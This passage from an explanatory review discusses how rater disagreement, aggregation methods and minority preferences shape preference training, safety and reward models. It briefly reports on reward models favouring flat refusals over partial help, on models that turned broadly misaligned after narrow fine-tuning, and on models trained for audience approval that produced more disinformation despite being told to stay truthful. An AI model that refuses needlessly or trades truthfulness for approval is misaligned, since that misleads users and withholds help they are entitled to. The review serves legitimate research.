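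The raters used a five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", to judge whether each answer was toxic, stereotyped, helpful, sensitive and emotionally aware. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 question-and-answer pairs, or 5,475 for each quality. At least two people rated every pair, and their ratings differed 85.3% of the time. That figure overstates the conflict because it counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as different.

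Ali and colleagues report that men had 18% lower odds than women of giving an answer a higher toxicity rating. If a woman had an even chance of agreeing that an answer was toxic, a man's chance would be about 45%. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black raters had 44% higher odds than White raters. Neither politics nor ethnicity made a significant difference to toxicity ratings. Black and White raters had differed most about harm in the DIVE image dataset, however, so a group that stands out on one topic may not stand out on another.

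### Models trained on one group's ratings

The researchers trained models on these ratings with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model directly using pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but an answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one.

The researchers trained seven uncensored models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and gave the two groups in each comparison equal numbers of ratings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 for toxicity and either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness. The table shows the average differences across the seven models.

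| Ratings used in training | Quality measured | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White raters' instead of Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

These differences were small but statistically significant, and they appeared only in the quality whose ratings the models were trained on. For example, models trained on conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness were not significantly more toxic than models trained on liberals' ratings of it. Agreement within each group was low, so none of the models learned a standard that a whole group shared.

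The results on emotional awareness are hard to interpret because GPT-4o-mini scored the answers. Black raters found more emotional awareness than White raters did in the same answers. If GPT-4o-mini scores more like White raters, a model trained on Black raters' judgements could score lower while suiting Black users better. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with the automated scores 85% of the time on average, but this doesn't show whether the scores are closer to one group's judgements. To find out, raters from both groups would have to judge the trained models' answers.

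### Five ways to handle disagreement

Ali and colleagues then compared five ways of preparing the toxicity ratings for training. All five made the models less toxic than before.

| What the developer keeps | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each pair, rounded | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating, chosen at random | −0.146 |
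| Only the pairs on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that including more perspectives improves safety rather than reducing it.

The number of ratings explains little of the gap between keeping every rating, which leaves 5,475, and majority vote, which leaves 1,761. Averaging also leaves one rating per pair, but it achieved 0.071 of the 0.084 improvement over majority vote. Having few ratings probably does explain the poor result for unanimous pairs, because raters agreed on only about 15% of pairs, or roughly 260. Some uncertainty remains because the paper doesn't report how many pairs of preferred and rejected answers each method produced for DPO.

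The success of averaging also weakens the claim that preserving disagreement made the models safer. An average hides disagreement, since ratings of 1 and 5 give the same result as two ratings of 3. But it keeps information about degree, which majority vote often loses when there are few raters. If two raters disagree, or three raters choose three different points on the scale, there is no majority and the method picks one of their ratings at random. Majority vote barely did better than choosing one rater at random, which is what we'd expect if many of its labels came from tie-breaks. Toxicity also fell more with finer rating scales, by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two.

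The average of 3.1 raters per pair also limits what the experiment can show about minorities. Black people made up 12.6% of the raters. If three raters are drawn at random, there is a 67% chance that none is Black and a 4% chance that two or more are. Most disagreements therefore can't have been between Black raters and everyone else. A rater who disagrees with the other two may also have misread the answer. The experiment supports keeping individual, graded ratings, but it doesn't show that listening to a minority group made the models safer.

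It also provides little evidence about case B, because the raters judged whether answers were toxic, and training always favoured the less toxic ones. A member of the group in case B could honestly mark a demeaning joke as toxic and still prefer it. This is another reason to ask about harm separately, as Safe RLHF does.

The gains may also be smaller in an ordinary RLHF system. Ali and colleagues trained models for both low toxicity and emotional awareness, comparing DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses numerical rewards. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020. All seven models were also uncensored, so they had more toxicity to remove than most commercial chatbots do.

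### Majority vote on hateful and offensive posts

Training on majority-vote labels may also make a model overconfident. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the posts used for training. In 405 (42.6%) of the 950 disputed test posts, they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive.

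Muhumuza and colleagues say that disagreement is concentrated at the line between hate and offence. A large share of disputed posts do fall there, but in the other 57.4% at least one worker saw nothing wrong. Their significance test supports a slightly different claim, that workers disagreed more often about posts labelled offensive (67.9%) than about those labelled hateful (50.5%) or normal (35.5%).

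The words that workers highlighted to justify their labels are better evidence that carelessness doesn't explain the disputes. When two workers disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, their highlighted words overlapped substantially 73.1% of the time. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels, which suggests that they used different thresholds.

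The researchers then trained three classifiers based on BERT, an older language model. One learned the majority's label, and another learned the share of votes for each label. The third had a separate predictor for each of 106 workers and averaged their predictions.

| | Majority label | Vote shares | Individual workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
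| Accuracy on disputed posts labelled offensive | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong about hateful or offensive | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training can't fix the labels, and that developers should change how they collect them. The accuracy figures only weakly support this, because they appear to treat the majority's label as correct even on disputed posts. A classifier that predicted the dissenting worker's label would be marked wrong. When workers split two to one, a worker chosen at random from the three would match the majority only 67% of the time, so 58% is not as poor as it looks next to 80%.

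The classifier trained on majority labels had fairly high confidence in its wrong predictions about hateful and offensive posts. A platform that sent only uncertain cases to human moderators would therefore miss many of these errors. Training the classifier to predict individual workers' labels made its uncertainty more appropriate, but made it less accurate on disputed posts.

The study covers one family of models and one dataset, HateXplain, which doesn't record the workers' demographics. There is therefore no way to tell whether the dissenters shared a background or had different personal thresholds. The missing demographics also ruled out a test of jury learning, whose juries reversed about one in seven of a conventional model's decisions. Muhumuza and colleagues didn't test RLHF reward models, but they hypothesize that these become overconfident in the same way. They recommend replacing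 separate labels with a graded scale of harm, and Ali and colleagues' results with finer scales give this some support.

Choosing who rates the data can also improve a model's performance. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) reports that models trained on labels from African American or LGBTQ raters can perform better than models trained on larger datasets from randomly assigned raters.

### Reward models that undervalue partial answers

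A reward model can also misjudge what people want when no minority is involved. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to evaluate eight chatbot answers each, for a total of 3,840 evaluations. The answers responded to requests that could be innocent or harmful, and the researchers assigned a motive for every request. For example, somebody asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend a particular group.

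The chatbot complied fully, refused flatly, refused with an explanation, suggested a safer topic, or complied partially by giving general information without usable details and without openly refusing. Participants liked full compliance best, whatever their motive. Partial compliance came second, and it harmed their view of the chatbot less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

Zheng and colleagues then scored the same types of answer with five widely used reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. These often ranked partial compliance last, and several ranked a flat refusal first when the request came with a malicious motive. Training on such scores would push a chatbot away from partial compliance, the kind of refusal that users mind least. The nine chatbots in the study rarely complied partially.

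The reward models' low scores for partial compliance may be partly justified, because the researchers' definition calls for deliberately vague or incomplete answers, and vagueness is usually a fault. The participants were playing roles, and people with real motives might react differently. The participants liked full compliance even when requests were malicious, which shows why user satisfaction can't replace a safety policy.

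The study suggests an extra check for case A. Partial compliance resembles giving the general facts about a drug that a strict policy might allow. If a reward model scores those facts below a flat refusal, the developer should show the same answers to a new sample of raters before concluding that the majority outvoted drug users, because most raters may prefer the facts too.

### Training on unpopular or hostile material

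Another reason for caution about minority tastes is emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow makes a model behave badly in general. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on conversations in which the assistant expressed unpopular but harmless tastes in music, architecture and similar subjects. The model then gave misaligned answers to 15.9% of unrelated test questions. Training on popular tastes had a notably smaller effect.

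The result should worry a developer who plans to train a separate model on an unusual group's preferences. But Woodruff used AI-written conversations that contained only unpopular tastes, not human ratings from a mixed pool. One reader of the research note also asked whether the model had become evil or just contrarian. In case A, it would be worth checking whether a model trained to give frank drug advice also became reckless about other subjects.

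Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) came closer to case B in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*. They trained small language models on Twitter posts by US Republicans and Democrats, then had the models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". The odds of a negative sentence were 1.8 times as high for "They are" as for "We are" before this training, and 6.5 times as high after it.

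In a further test with GPT-2, Hu and colleagues removed from the training posts all positive sentences about the writers' own side and all negative sentences about the other side. Both biases fell to about their original level or lower. Removing only half of either type made little difference, which counts against partly discounting hostile material. However, the models were small and learned from partisans' own writing, not their ratings. The study also measured how negative the sentences were, not whether they harmed anyone.

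A model can become better at sounding like a community without becoming safer for its members. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) presents a method that needs no ratings. The method collects replies that a community has accepted and favours new replies that resemble those accepted in similar conversations. In eating disorder communities, AI judges assessing relevance and authenticity preferred the resulting model to one trained conventionally on the same material in 54% to 58% of comparisons. On a forum like r/proed, a reply that recommends a dangerous diet could be judged both relevant and authentic.

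In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win the approval of simulated audiences and measured harmful content. On a simulated social network, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Training for approval can evidently increase harm, but these audiences didn't represent a minority that wanted harmful content.

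### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on ratings from a group that favours content harmful to outsiders and then measured the harm to those outsiders. One based on case B could work as follows:

1. Recruit people who consistently prefer jokes that demean a particular group, and confirm their preference on new jokes some weeks later. Demographics would be a poor way to find them. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) instead grouped raters by measured attitudes, such as empathy and beliefs about the harm of hate speech.
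2. Have these people and a general pool of raters judge the same pairs of answers. Match each demeaning joke with an equally funny one that demeans nobody, and include plenty of ordinary requests.
3. Train a reward model and a language model on each of the mixtures in the table, using equally many comparisons every time.
4. Ask members of the demeaned group to score the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

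| Ratings used in training | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| General pool only | The effect of further training in itself |
| General pool with 5%, 20% or 50% from people who enjoy the jokes | How harm changes as the group's share grows |
| People who enjoy the jokes only | The effect of a separate group model |
| The same people, with a shared limit on the harm in every answer | Whether a safety floor contains the effect |
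| People with an unusual but harmless taste, such as a love of puns | Whether unpopular preferences cause problems by themselves |

The model trained on the general pool is needed as a control because even ordinary training data can make a model more toxic. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that training Mistral on Dolly, a general-purpose dataset, raised both the average and the maximum toxicity of its answers to harmful requests. The pun-lovers' model would help separate the effects of contempt from the kind of effect Woodruff found.

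The researchers should test requests for jokes and requests unrelated to humour, such as a job reference or medical advice for a member of the demeaned group. The worked example for case B predicts how often a model would tell the jokes if asked, but not whether it would also write colder references. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 2% to 4%, the researchers would need about 1,140 answers from each model.

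Scoring the answers would expose people to contempt for their own group. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend proper pay, clear warnings, voluntary participation and mental health support for such work. The scores also wouldn't measure what happens when users post the jokes elsewhere, so the researchers should include requests for jokes in bulk.

A similar experiment could test case A. Drug users would supply the ratings, and clinicians and drug-checking staff would judge whether each answer made an overdose more or less likely. Some test questions should come from users who appear to be fourteen.
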